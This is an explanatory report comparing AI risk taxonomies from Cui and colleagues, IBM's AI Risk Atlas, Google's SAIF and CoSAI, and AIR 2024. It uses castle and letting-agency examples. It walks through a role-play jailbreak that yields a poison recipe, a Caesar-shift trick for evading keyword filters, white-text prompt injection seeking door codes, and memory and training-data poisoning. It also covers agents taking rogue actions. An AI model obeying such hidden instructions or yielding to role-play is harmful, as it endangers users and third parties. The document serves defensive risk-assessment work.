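The Chinese content tests cover a model's training data and its answers. Two other taxonomies also cover the stages in between. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a language-model system into an input module, a language model, a toolchain and an output module. IBM's AI Risk Atlas, an online catalogue, uses a similar sequence of training data, inference (when a trained model processes a request) and output. It also has groups for non-technical and agentic risks, which don't belong to any one stage.

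### Four modules and 12 risks

Cui and colleagues, most of them from Tsinghua University and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, published their survey in January 2024. They wanted to help engineers quickly trace a risk to the parts of the system that need attention, whereas most earlier taxonomies classified what was wrong with a model's output.

The input module receives a user's request and filters it. The language model module contains both the model and its training data, which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT keep in separate layers. The toolchain module consists of the software, hardware and outside tools for building and running the model. The output module checks the answer before the user sees it.

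| Module | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Not-suitable-for-work prompts | Requests on unsafe subjects such as crime, insults or physical harm |
| Input | Adversarial prompts | Prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Language model | Privacy leakage | Personal details that the model picked up from its training data |
| Language model | Toxicity and bias tendencies | Abuse and stereotypes in the training data |
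| Language model | Hallucinations | Nonsensical, unfaithful or factually wrong content |
| Language model | Vulnerability to model attacks | Copying the model, extracting or poisoning its data, misleading it, wasting its computing power |
| Toolchain | Software development tools | Flaws in programming languages, release pipelines and machine learning frameworks |
| Toolchain | Hardware platforms | Attacks on processors, memory and networks |
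| Toolchain | External tools | False facts or malicious instructions from search engines and other services |
| Output | Harmful content | Bias, toxicity or private information in an answer |
| Output | Untruthful content | Factual errors, or a summary that contradicts its source |
| Output | Unhelpful uses | Cheating, copyright violation, cyberattacks, bad legal or medical advice |

The name of the last risk is misleading, because the risk includes cases where the model is very useful to criminals. Cui and colleagues cite a warning from Europol, the European Union's police agency, that criminal organisations had used language models to build ransomware and other malware.

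The 12 risks break down into 44 topics. The extra detail is especially useful for hallucination, which Cui and colleagues trace to five sources. Suppose a castle installs a chatbot in its visitor centre. The chatbot could make five kinds of mistake:

- It forecasts tomorrow's weather without any weather data, which is a gap in its knowledge.
- It gives the wrong year for a siege because a web page in its training data did.
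- It learned about two earls with the same name and recalls the wrong one.
- A visitor insists that the keep is Roman, and the chatbot goes along with him to stay consistent with the conversation.
- The random element in choosing each word sends an answer in the wrong direction, and later words build on the error.

A live weather feed would fix the first mistake but do nothing about the Roman keep.

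Cui and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can leak personal data. In memorisation, the model continues a passage from its training data, so prompting it with a particular greeting produces the email address that originally followed it. In association, the model connects facts about a person and supplies the address when someone asks for "the email address of Alice". Association can leak more because the attacker needs to know only something about Alice, not the original text.

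The output risks largely repeat the model risks. Bias, toxicity and privacy leakage appear in both modules, and untruthful content is mostly the result of hallucination, which is listed as a model risk. As with TC260's duplicate entries, this overlap helps with choosing remedies but not with counting incidents, because one leaked address could go under either module.

### Python, processors and search engines in the toolchain

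Cui and colleagues point out that earlier surveys rarely discussed the toolchain. Its development tools include the programming language, which for most language model developers is Python. Flaws in the Python interpreter have let attackers exhaust a machine's processor and memory. Developers also use automated pipelines to test and release code, and researchers have found exploitable plugins in one such system, GitLab CI, that could expose a model's code and training data. Machine learning frameworks have flaws too, including one in PyTorch that risked letting outsiders run code of their choice. The software that resizes images before they reach a model can also be a target, because an attacker can design a picture whose content changes when it is shrunk.

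Some hardware attacks need no flaw in the model's code. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers a model's parameters from indirect signs of the graphics processor's activity. A rowhammer attack disturbs a computer's memory and can alter the parameters stored there. An attacker can also disrupt training across many servers by sending bursts of traffic over the network that connects them.

Of the parts of the toolchain, the castle is most likely to choose the external tools itself. If its chatbot looks up train times through a search engine, an unreliable site can add false facts to the prompt. A malicious tool provider can hide instructions in what the tool returns, to make the model reveal information from its training data or from visitors' messages.

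This module is necessary because better training and stricter content filters can't prevent every leak. For example, ChatGPT once exposed users' chat histories because of vulnerabilities in an open-source library that connects programs to Redis, a type of database.

Cui et al. define the toolchain module as covering both development and deployment, so it groups together problems that different people have to fix at different times. A compromised release pipeline can damage a model before a customer licenses it, while a compromised search plugin affects only the finished chatbot. An engineer who has traced a fault to the toolchain may still not know whether to call the model's developer or the plugin's maker.

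### One jailbreak, three modules

Suppose a visitor asks the castle's chatbot how to make an undetectable poison, and it refuses. He then asks it to play a court poisoner teaching an apprentice in a murder mystery set in 1450, and to stay in character throughout. After eight friendly messages about banquets and herbs, the chatbot, still in character, gives him a usable recipe.

An attack can get past a keyword filter in the input module if it contains few forbidden words. Cui et al. explain that these filters are weak because people can express the same request in too many ways. An attacker can even encrypt the request. For example, moving each letter three places along the alphabet turns "bank" into "edqn", which won't be on a list of sensitive words, but a capable model can decode it.

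The language model had learned about poisons from its training data. Its alignment training had taught it to refuse the direct question but didn't stop it from answering in the play. The output module then let an actual recipe through, perhaps because its filter classified the text as fiction.

Cui and colleagues list jailbreaks under the input module. That is a reasonable place to look for the attack, but an engineer who looked only there for a fix would miss others. Their example of a risk that crosses modules is privacy leakage, which they attribute to the input, the language model and the toolchain, with a remedy for each. They omit the output module from that example, although they list privacy leakage there too. Jailbreaks should likewise be traced through all four modules, with a remedy for each.

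A common way to find the cause of an accident is to ask which failure made the difference. That doesn't settle who owns this jailbreak, because success in any of the three modules would have kept the recipe from the visitor. Each module has a plausible claim:

- **Input.** The castle can improve this filter without touching the model. But the filter has to guess what people want, and a novelist might send the same eight messages as a poisoner.
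- **Language model.** Every product built on the model shares its weakness, so one repair by the developer would protect them all. The castle can't make that repair.
- **Output.** This filter can judge the recipe itself and needs to know nothing about the visitor's intentions. It comes too late if the model has already used a tool, for example to order chemicals.

The weakness lies most clearly in the language model, because a jailbreak succeeds only if the model complies. The castle should still be responsible for the incident, since it put the model in front of the public and controls both filters. A good incident record would therefore have separate fields for where the attack entered, which weakness it exploited and which safeguard failed last. Google's Secure AI Framework separates some of these questions by marking where a risk is introduced, exposed and mitigated.

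Assigning jailbreaks to a single module would also distort testing. Suppose the input filter misses 20% of ordinary harmful requests, the model answers 10% of those it receives, and the output filter misses 30% of the resulting answers. If these failures are independent, only 0.6% of harmful requests succeed. Disguising the requests could raise the three rates to 90%, 60% and 80%, and then 43% would succeed. Three teams that each tested their own module with plain requests would miss this weakness.

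### The 95 entries in IBM's atlas

The atlas builds on white papers about foundation models from IBM's AI Ethics Board. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Risk Atlas* that IBM wanted a shared vocabulary, a way to spot risks that nobody could yet measure, and a basis for deciding which risks matter for a particular use. IBM has used the atlas to start conversations with companies that are considering AI. A company can plan a response to the relevant risks and document why it set the others aside.

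The first version of their paper, from March 2025, had four groups. The second, from July 2025, added the agentic group and gave the number of risks under each heading, 95 in total.

| Group | Risks | Headings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 16 | Data laws (3), privacy (3), transparency (2), intellectual property (2), accuracy (2), value alignment (2), fairness (1), robustness (1) |
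| Inference | 18 | Prompt attacks (9), manipulation of model behaviour (3), privacy (3), intellectual property (2), accuracy (1) |
| Output | 21 | Misuse (6), value alignment (5), explainability (4), intellectual property (2), fairness (2), robustness (1), privacy (1) |
| Non-technical | 18 | Societal impact (8), governance (7), legal compliance (3) |
| Agentic | 22 | Governance (6), robustness (4), societal impact (4), fairness (2), privacy (2), value alignment (2), computational inefficiency (1), explainability (1) |

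These are the latest published counts. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (October 2026) still describes the atlas as having the same five groups.

The castle jailbreak could fit several entries in IBM's atlas. Jailbreaking comes under inference, as does the "social hacking attack", in which someone uses role-playing or a hypothetical scenario to persuade a model. The poison recipe could count as harmful output or dangerous use, both of which come under output. IBM thus separates the attack from its result more clearly than Cui and colleagues do, but it also lists jailbreaking alongside techniques for carrying it out.

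The atlas has no group for risks in ordinary software and hardware. The agentic group includes attacks on an agent's tools, but a flaw in PyTorch or a side-channel attack on a processor doesn't clearly fit any group. Cui and colleagues' toolchain module is a useful supplement for a company that runs its own models.

IBM also tags each risk by its relationship to newer technology. *AI risk atlas*, the catalogue's main page, defines three tags. Traditional risks, such as data poisoning, apply to older models as well as generative ones. Amplified risks, such as job losses, may also exist in older models, but generative AI increases them. Specific risks, such as hallucination, are new with generative AI. A bank that has checked its credit models for years could use the tags to find risks it probably has no procedure for yet.

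IBM's tags are judgements and can change. In February 2025, IBM tagged the nonconsensual use of someone's face or voice as amplified by generative AI. By July, it had changed the tag to "specific to generative AI", although deepfakes predate today's chatbots. IBM similarly tags agentic risks as amplified by agents or specific to them. It tags *Attack on AI agents’ external resources risk for AI* as specific to agents, although Cui and colleagues had described much the same attack on tools in January 2024.

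### Misuse inside the path, society outside it

IBM lists six misuse risks in the output group: spreading disinformation, spreading toxicity, dangerous use, nonconsensual use, improper usage and non-disclosure (failing to tell people that AI made something). Bagehorn and colleagues do not explain why these risks belong there, but it is probably because most of them cause harm through what the model produces. For example, a person planning a disinformation campaign needs false articles or pictures, and somebody can detect these in the output.

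Improper usage fits less well in the output category. IBM defines it as using a model for a purpose it was not designed for, so the mistake happens before the model produces anything. If the castle used its visitor chatbot to decide which job applicants to interview, the right remedy would be to stop the plan at the start rather than filter the output.

Most legal and social risks are in the non-technical group because, like the job losses in TC260's derivative class, they have no single source within the system. Piorkowski and colleagues explain that effects on jobs, communities and the environment may not be identifiable from any component and may have to be assessed in other ways. An engineer could not find out whether the chatbot will replace two guides by inspecting the castle's data, model and prompts.

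Some legal risks still fall in the technical groups, however. Limits on using, collecting or transferring data come under training data, and copyright infringement comes under output. These placements make sense because the developer can act on each risk at a known point. The non-technical group includes some technical failures, such as choosing the wrong metric to measure a risk, so "outside the running system" would describe it better.

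The agentic group does not fit the sequence from input to output at all, because it describes a type of system and not a place where risks originate. Ten of its 22 risks concern governance or society, which belong in the non-technical group when the system is not an agent. Job losses, environmental damage and the loss of human agency therefore appear twice. If the castle lets its chatbot sell tickets as well as answer questions, it has to read both groups and remove the duplicates.

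### Links from one taxonomy to another

Bagehorn and colleagues link the entries in IBM's atlas to those in other taxonomies, so that a company that has already sorted its risks under one scheme doesn't have to start again for each new customer or regulator. A typical entry has a description, an explanation of why the risk matters, a public example where one exists, and a list of related risks in other taxonomies.

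As Bagehorn and colleagues show it, the entry on hallucination has two links. One leads to "confabulation", a nearly identical risk in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The other leads to "overreliance" in a list of ten language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Overreliance means trusting a model too much, which makes its hallucinations dangerous. The castle could reduce overreliance with a notice beside the screen, but the notice wouldn't make the chatbot more accurate. A company that treated a link as proof that two risks are the same could think it had dealt with one risk when it had dealt only with a related one.

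The links are stored in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them. Its structure draws on AIRO, a formal vocabulary for AI risks based on the proposed EU AI Act and ISO risk standards. The graph can connect a risk to similar risks, tests that measure it and actions that reduce it. Some of those actions come from NIST's framework. Others are automatic detectors, such as IBM's Granite Guardian, which can run beside a model and check for prompt injection or social bias.

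IBM publishes the graph in open-source software, originally called Risk Atlas Nexus and now AI Atlas Nexus. According to IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus*, the links are proposed mappings, so they do not represent agreements between the organisations concerned. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, count nine taxonomies in the system and note that users can add their own. In IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart*, a run in November 2025 loaded 556 risks. Many of these are different names for similar problems, so the links are necessary and a company needs help choosing which risks to read about.

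### Choosing risks for the castle's chatbot

Piorkowski and colleagues designed a method for this choice, starting with five risks from the atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on the use of a model, and personal information in data. Five researchers with five to nine years of experience with AI risks, including one author of the paper, then stated the conditions under which each risk might be present. They produced 14 conditions, with one to five for each risk.

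Piorkowski and colleagues turned the conditions into questions and divided these into three questionnaires. A project owner answers the first when defining the use. A data scientist answers the second when the organisation acquires a model, and the third once both the use and the model are known. Their illustration is a chatbot in a tourist attraction's visitor centre, with three of the five risks. For the castle, the answers might look like this:

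| Question | Castle's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will the input include content from people? | Yes, visitors type their own questions | Go on to the next question |
| Could the users include malicious outsiders? | Yes, anyone can buy a ticket | Go on to the next question |
| Could those outsiders send inputs and see the output? | Yes | Flag prompt injection |
| Did anyone screen the training data for hateful or abusive content? | The documentation has no answer | Flag toxic output |
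| Did anyone find such content, and remove it? | The documentation has no answer | Keep the flag |
| Do the model's terms permit this use? | Yes | No flag for usage restrictions |

Prompt injection needs all three of its conditions, so a "no" to any of the first three questions would remove the flag. For toxic output, by contrast, Piorkowski and colleagues recommend raising the flag when there is no evidence either way, but they let each organisation set the final rule according to its tolerance for risk.

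A flag marks only a potential risk. Reviewers then use open questions about the problem, the users and the people affected to decide whether the risk matters. The castle's reviewers would probably keep both flags, because school groups use the visitor centre and an abusive answer to a ten-year-old would be a serious failure. They might reasonably drop the flag for toxic output if the chatbot only helped two archivists sort floor plans.

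The second question can miss a prompt injection risk. Suppose the castle uses the same model to summarise emails from the public, and only its own staff can operate the tool. The staff are not malicious outsiders, so the answer is "no" and prompt injection is not flagged. But an outsider can hide instructions in an email that the model reads, which the atlas lists as an "indirect instructions attack". The question should be whether malicious people, including non-users, can get text into the prompt.

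Developers often disclose little about their training data, so the rule for missing evidence could flag toxic output as a risk for almost every licensed model. Flagging it would be prudent, but it wouldn't help the castle choose between two suppliers.

Extending the questionnaires to the whole atlas would take considerable work. Five risks needed 14 conditions, an average of 2.8 each. At that rate, the 77 risks outside the non-technical group would need about 216 conditions. Experts would also have to update them as the technology changed.

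Vejsbjerg and colleagues use a language model to avoid this work. The user describes the planned system, then chooses a taxonomy and a model to act as judge. The judge reasons step by step about which risks apply and returns a list for the user to review. In their example, a medical chatbot assesses patients' symptoms and gives advice based on their medical history. With NIST's taxonomy, the list includes data privacy, information integrity and confabulation. The user can select confabulation to see its definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible controls and suitable tests.

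A judge model can cover hundreds of risks in minutes, but it may well return a different list if someone rewrites the description. A questionnaire records exactly which answer produced each flag. A cautious company could use the model to produce the first list and the questionnaires to check the risks that would do the most damage.

### No measurements of accuracy

Neither IBM method has a published test of whether it finds the right risks. Piorkowski and colleagues describe and illustrate their design, but they did not try the questionnaires on real project owners or data scientists. Their panel helped write the method, so the panel's opinions aren't an independent check.

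Vejsbjerg and colleagues report more than 5,700 visits to their online demonstration and positive informal feedback from users. They also tried the software with one of IBM's main products and report strong customer interest. None of this shows that the lists are accurate, because a visitor may like a tool that returns 15 plausible risks without noticing that it missed the most important one.

Cui and colleagues list three contributions: a survey of risks and remedies, the taxonomy, and its broader coverage. They do not list a test of whether the four modules help engineers locate faults faster. Their review of benchmarks concerns the safety of language models, not whether the taxonomy works.

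Researchers could run a basic test of the selection methods without much difficulty. They could write 50 descriptions of AI systems, have independent experts mark the relevant risks for each, and compare the tool's lists with the experts'. Suppose the experts mark 12 risks for the castle, and the tool returns 20, of which nine match. Its recall, the share of relevant risks that it found, is 9/12, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its list that was relevant, is 9/20, or 45%. Recall matters more for a first list, because reviewers can delete an irrelevant risk but are unlikely to notice a missing one. The experts would first have to agree reasonably well with each other for their lists to serve as a standard.

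### Data rights, timing and agents in later work

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers the data, training and deployment of models more fully than the 2024 scheme. Cui and colleagues treat training data as part of the language model module and focus on whether it contains private, toxic, biased, false or poisoned material. IBM has a separate group for training data, which also covers whether a developer may use the data and can show where it came from. Under "data privacy rights alignment", for example, a person's request to have their data removed could force a company into an expensive retraining of its model.

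IBM's atlas also lists the risk of retraining a model on its own unchecked answers. If the castle trained its chatbot further on last summer's conversations, the invented weather forecasts would become training data for next summer's chatbot. This resembles the synthetic-data risk in TC260's version 3.0. Data and deployment were easier to separate in 2024, when fewer systems learned from or stored what happened in use.

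Piorkowski and colleagues also map each risk to stages of development, which is useful because people can sometimes identify a risk before the relevant component exists. If visitors must type their names and dates of birth to book a tour, the castle can foresee a privacy risk before it has chosen a model or written a prompt. With a scheme based only on modules, the castle would look for that risk in a system that doesn't exist yet.

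The largest addition concerns agents. Cui and colleagues already covered outside tools, but most of the tool risks they list concern false or malicious text coming into the model. The later agentic entries also cover what the model does with its tools. In a "function calling hallucination", the model calls the wrong tool or gives a tool the wrong values, so a family that asks for four castle tickets might be charged for 40. In "redundant actions", it may repeat the same step without making progress, for instance by repeatedly reserving and cancelling a tour. An agent may also pass a visitor's personal details to another tool that doesn't need them.

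Output filters offer little protection here, because the ticket agent can write a polite confirmation after charging for 40 tickets. The check has to come between the model's decision and the tool's action, and Cui and colleagues' four modules have no separate place for it.

IBM has started to use agents for monitoring as well. Bagehorn and colleagues describe GAF-Guard, a system in which agents identify the risks of a planned use and then set up detectors to watch the deployed model almost in real time. The castle would no longer have to move its list of risks into a monitoring tool by hand. But the selection step is untested, and if the first agent missed a risk, the later ones might never set up a detector for it.

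## Google's Secure AI Framework risk map

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is Google's guidance for building and running AI systems securely. According to Google's *Why SAIF?*, the company released it in 2023 as a public version of its internal framework. Its risk map is close to the incident record needed for the castle's jailbreak. For each of 15 risks, Google marks separately where the risk enters a system, where people can encounter it and where they can act against it.

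### Twelve components in four areas

Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides AI development into four areas:

| Area | Components |
|---|---|
| Data | Data sources; filtering and processing; the final training data |
| Infrastructure | Model frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; storage for data and models; model serving (the systems that make a finished model available to applications) |
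| Model | The model; input handling; output handling |
| Application | The application; agents and plugins |

The areas look much like the four layers of Alibaba Cloud and CAICT, but some contents are placed differently. Google puts training under infrastructure because, according to its *Secure AI Development Primer*, framework code and the training process support the development of a model. It also puts the filters on questions and answers in the model area, whereas Alibaba Cloud and CAICT put them in the application layer. A fault "in the model" may therefore mean different things in the two schemes.

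The lower half of the map shows how developers create a model, and the upper half shows how companies build applications on it. The model appears once, in the centre. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that now maintains its own version, says the designers considered drawing the model three times, in training, in storage and in production. The designers also accept that model serving could reasonably come after the model instead of beneath it.

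### Data poisoning, step by step

Google's guided tour of the diagram, *SAIF Risk Map*, defines the three marks. A risk is *introduced* in the components where systems, processes or people could bring it into development, *exposed* where security staff, systems or users can recognise or encounter it, and *mitigated* where an organisation can reduce or repair it.

Suppose a letting agency wants a model to choose a tradesperson whenever a tenant reports a fault. It downloads an open model and trains it further on old repair tickets. Of these tickets, 1,000 are for leaks, and 50 of those jobs went to a plumber whose sister works at the agency. She adds 200 false tickets, each recording a quick, cheap repair by her brother.

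Google's risk map shows that data poisoning can be introduced before an organisation collects the data, during processing and training, or in storage. In this case, the sister tampered with stored tickets, so the risk entered through infrastructure. According to the primer, false text on public web pages can also poison data, a bug in an automatic labelling program can have the same effect as sabotage, and people who rate a model's answers can deliberately reward wrong ones.

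The false tickets can first be exposed when the agency filters and processes its data. The brother's share of the leaks has jumped from 5% to about 21%, and *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Beanish, 2025) recommends automatic checks for shifts like this. Evaluation could also expose them, but less reliably. If the agency splits its tickets at random into a training set and a test set, both will contain false tickets, and a model that favours the brother will score well. The last place Google marks is the model itself, once it starts sending him to every leak. A backdoor would be harder to spot unless a test happened to include its trigger.

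Google places the mitigations early in development. The agency should clean the data, restrict who can edit the tickets and check that nobody has altered them. The primer also recommends recording where data came from and what happened to it, so that the agency can find every model trained on the false tickets.

Google's map shows no mitigation for poisoning in the application area. The agency could still add a safeguard there by capping the share of jobs that any one firm receives, which would limit the damage even if nobody discovered the cause.

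### Prompt injection, step by step

The agency now lets its assistant read tenants' emails and look up records. A stranger posing as a tenant emails a complaint about a cold boiler. In white text on the email's white background, he adds an instruction for the assistant to reply with the door codes of all the empty flats.

**Introduced.** Google treats prompt injection as inherent in AI models, because they can confuse instructions with input data. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) explains that current language models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. The model receives the agency's standing instructions and the stranger's email together. No mistake by the agency created this weakness, and perfectly clean training data would not remove it.

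The risk is **exposed** during use, in input handling and in the model. The agency's input filter checks the email first and may detect the hidden text. If it doesn't, the model may follow the instructions in that text.

Google's map places **mitigation** in the handling of inputs and outputs, and in training, tuning and evaluation. The agency can screen emails for hidden commands and block any reply that contains a door code. The model's developer can train it on examples of attacks and test the result. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not remove the underlying confusion.

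A scheme with one place per risk would hide some of the remedies, as with the castle's jailbreak. Three marks give the agency a reason to improve its email filter and the developer a reason to train the model better.

Google also counts jailbreaks as a type of prompt injection, so the castle's poison recipe has the same marks on the map as the boiler email. The Chinese editorial *亦正亦邪大模型* distinguished the two attacks by their target. CoSAI gives this inconsistent naming as one reason for the map, since people have called much the same attack prompt injection, instruction hijacking, prompt hacking and jailbreaking.

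### The 15 risks and who should act

Google's *Risks* assigns each risk to the model's creator, its consumer or both. A creator trains or develops a model, for itself or for others. A consumer builds products on a model, so the letting agency is a consumer, but the tenant who writes to its assistant is not. The agency is also a creator because it trained its model further.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can mitigate it |
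|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters training data to change the model's behaviour | Creator |
| Unauthorised training data | A developer trains on data it has no right to use | Creator |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code, its learned parameters or software it depends on | Creator |
| Excessive data handling | An organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creator |
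| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that puts the model into service | Both |
| Denial of ML (machine learning) service | Too many requests, or very costly ones, make the model unavailable | Consumer |
| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by studying its answers | Consumer |
| Insecure integrated component | A flaw in a plugin, library or application lets attackers in | Consumer |
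| Prompt injection | The model obeys commands that someone has slipped into its prompt | Both |
| Model evasion | Small changes to an input make the model misread it | Both |
| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private or confidential data | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts that were not in its training data | Both |
| Insecure model output | Nobody properly checks the output before it reaches a user or another program | Consumer |
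| Rogue actions | An agent does something unintended, by accident or because of an attack | Consumer |

Some of these assignments are too narrow. Google assigns data poisoning only to creators, although its *Controls* lists four of the five remedies as suitable for consumers that store models themselves. It also assigns excessive data handling only to creators, but its example is Samsung, a customer that banned ChatGPT after private source code leaked through employees' prompts.

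Curry and Beanish divide the work in more detail between Google and the companies that use its cloud. For example, Google filters the training data for its Gemini models, and a company that trains a model further has to screen the data it adds. The division is helpful, though many of the measures they suggest to customers are Google Cloud products.

### The cost in simplicity

For five of the 15 risks, all three marks fall within one area, so a single layer would have been enough. Model theft, for example, enters, appears and is mitigated in storage and serving, which are both infrastructure. The marks for the other ten risks spread over at least two areas, so a single layer would have left out at least one area.

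The extra detail makes the map slow to use. The guided tour has 48 steps, and a manager counting how many of last year's incidents were "model problems" can get three different answers, depending on which mark she uses. For data poisoning, the introduction mark covers so much of development that it barely narrows down where the problem began. A company could solve the counting problem by choosing one mark for its statistics and using the others to guide repairs.

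"Exposed" also has two meanings. In the data poisoning entry, it refers to where the agency should look for the problem. In the model theft entry, Google writes that the risk is exposed if attackers target weaknesses in storage or serving, which describes the attack itself. The theft may go unnoticed because copying a model doesn't change how it works. A security team that used Google's exposure labels to decide where to put alarms would have to work out which meaning applied to each risk.

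Some of Google's explanations of where risks originate are also doubtful. Google attributes the disclosure of sensitive data partly to models being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. But a model that has memorised a tenant's door code could still repeat it with all randomness switched off.

### How agents joined the map

The earlier map showed agents and plugins as a single box in the application area, and Google attached two closely related risks to it. An insecure integrated component is a weakness in the connected software, such as a plugin that accepts commands without checking who sent them. Rogue actions depend more on how much the model is allowed to do. For example, a plugin that can cancel every repair in the city is dangerous when the model makes a mistake, even if the plugin itself is secure.

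In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced SAIF 2.0 in October 2025, with a separate map for agents. Google's *Focus on Agents* follows an agent's work from input to reply. In the letting agency's case, a perception component receives the boiler email and must separate trusted commands from untrusted text. The reasoning core then plans what to do, often revising the plan after each step. Díaz and colleagues warn that each revision gives hidden instructions another chance to redirect the agent.

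To carry out the plan, the agent uses tools, its memory, reference documents and sometimes other models. Google calls this stage orchestration. False information stored in memory can mislead the agent a month later, in a conversation with a different tenant. The final component, response rendering, formats the reply for the screen. It can leak data if the reply contains an image link that sends private details to an attacker's server when the tenant's browser loads it.

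Google uses "data poisoning" here for tampering with the documents an agent consults, as TC260 does in version 3.0, although Google's general definition covers only training and retraining data.

The list still has 15 risks in the agent map. Google focuses on two that agents make worse: rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. An agent may email the wrong person named Mike by mistake. An attacker may also plant a rule in a calendar invitation that makes the agent open the front door when its owner later says an unrelated word. By then, the owner has little reason to connect the open door with the invitation.

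Google recommends three controls for agents and expects consumers to implement all of them: user approval for actions that change data or that the agent takes on a user's behalf, the fewest possible permissions, and logs of what the agent did and why. This suits the agency, which knows that its assistant needs to book plumbers but doesn't need a list of door codes. But Google also makes consumers solely responsible for mitigating rogue actions, including those caused by the model's bad planning. The agency can limit the damage from bad planning, but usually only the model's developer can improve the planning. Google partly accounts for this in its *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, which includes a question about whether the underlying model has built-in protection against attacks and harmful output.

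### What CoSAI has done with the map

CoSAI began in July 2024 and has more than 45 partner organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) announced in September that Google had given the group the data behind its map. CoSAI publishes this data as the CoSAI Risk Map, in files that people can read as tables and security software can use directly.

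In October 2025 CoSAI split the map's old agent box into its parts and added diagrams linking each control to risks and components. It has also replaced Google's two roles, creator and consumer, with seven, including model provider and application developer. The letting agency could use these roles to distinguish the people who train its model from those who build the email assistant. Part of CoSAI's documentation still describes controls in terms of the two old roles. CoSAI also plans to show supply-chain risks on the map, which currently omits them because they can affect nearly every stage.

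Another document from the Coalition for Secure AI (2025) links the 15 risks to other security frameworks, including the OWASP list that IBM also uses. CoSAI says the links are its best effort and that the other organisations have not endorsed them. The document also describes the access an attacker needs. Poisoning requires a position in the supply chain, a service provider's access or an insider's privileges, while an ordinary user can attempt prompt injection. Because prompt injection requires less access, an agency with little money for security might start with the email filter.

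The same document assigns each risk to stages of the life cycle, but it is somewhat less precise than Google's map. CoSAI chooses the stages by considering where a risk enters, where it appears and where remedies work best, then combines the answers into one list. Its main example for prompt injection lists only runtime, when the finished system is in use. A developer reading only that entry would miss the training and testing that Google marks as remedies.

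### Harmful content, misuse and society

The map covers harmful content mainly through two entries. Prompt injection includes jailbreaks that produce unsafe content. Insecure model output covers answers that nobody properly checked, and Google's examples include a promotional email with a link to malware and a phishing email that a criminal requested. Neither entry lists kinds of harmful content, whereas the Chinese standard for generative AI lists 31 risks to test for. The agency would learn from the map that it needs an output filter, but not whether the filter should look for racial abuse, advice on self-harm or false claims about tenants' rights.

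The risk map covers misuse unevenly. Its entries for model theft, reverse engineering and denial of service concern harm to the organisation that owns or runs the model. If a landlord uses the assistant to write threatening letters to a tenant, the harm falls on somebody else, and the closest entry is again insecure model output. That entry includes a check on the text but no measure against the landlord, such as suspending his account, which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT would recommend. IBM's atlas, by contrast, has six separate entries for misuse.

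The map mostly leaves out ordinary errors and bias. Google counts a model's correct guess that a tenant is pregnant as a privacy incident, but treats a wrong guess as a factuality issue, which the map doesn't cover. CoSAI does list fairness among the possible effects of a risk, for example when a developer trains on unauthorised data. But if a model learned from lawful, untampered tickets to send slower repairs to poorer districts, that bias would have no clear entry. Job losses, emotional dependence and environmental damage also have no clear entry, although TC260 and IBM have groups for effects on society.

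Google replies that it never meant SAIF to cover all of this. In *Why SAIF?*, it calls the framework "just one part of a holistic approach to responsible AI development" and refers readers to its other practices for fairness, interpretability, privacy and safety. Elsewhere it aligns SAIF with the security and privacy parts of responsible AI. Google divides bug reports in a similar way. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct complaints about harmful content to the feedback button in each product rather than to the programme that pays researchers for finding security flaws. They explain that the button records the user's context and the model version, which the safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model.

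This is a fair defence of the map's scope. Security staff can't do much about falling demand for letting agents, so including it would make the list less useful to them. The division works less well for a small company than for Google, which has other teams and documents for the remaining risks. The letting agency may have only one engineer and one framework. She could work through all 15 risks, fix every problem she finds, and still have no reason to check whether tenants in poorer districts wait longer for a plumber.

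## Harmful content and user misuse in AIR 2024 and AILuminate

Google's risk map does not specify which harmful content an output filter should catch. Two taxonomies help by dividing the application layer much more finely. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) collects what governments and AI companies forbid and sorts it into 314 categories. MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops standard tests for AI, chose 12 hazards for its AILuminate benchmark. Each taxonomy has a test in which researchers send a model thousands of prompts and grade the replies.

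### From 24 documents to 314 categories

Zeng and colleagues started with eight government documents: the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and AI Act, the White House executive order on AI of October 2023, and five Chinese documents, including the 2024 safety requirements with their 31 content risks. They then added 16 policies from nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Cohere, Mistral, Stability AI, DeepSeek and Baidu. They left out Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, whose policies were too general to add new categories.

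Zeng and colleagues read every document line by line, grouped related passages and reworded them so that the same risk had the same name throughout. They did this by hand because a language model might have invented a risk that no document contained. OpenAI, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession, and mentioned accounting as well as law and medicine. Zeng and colleagues treated legal, medical and financial advice as risks that the two policies share and gave accounting a separate entry, all within the broader category of advice in heavily regulated industries.

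The result has four levels:

| Top-level group | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational risks | 2 | 6 | 38 | Malware, automated decisions |
| Content safety risks | 5 | 17 | 79 | Harassment, hate, self-harm |
| Societal risks | 5 | 14 | 52 | Fraud, political manipulation, defamation |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 4 | 8 | 145 | Privacy violations, discrimination |
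| Total | 16 | 45 | 314 | – |

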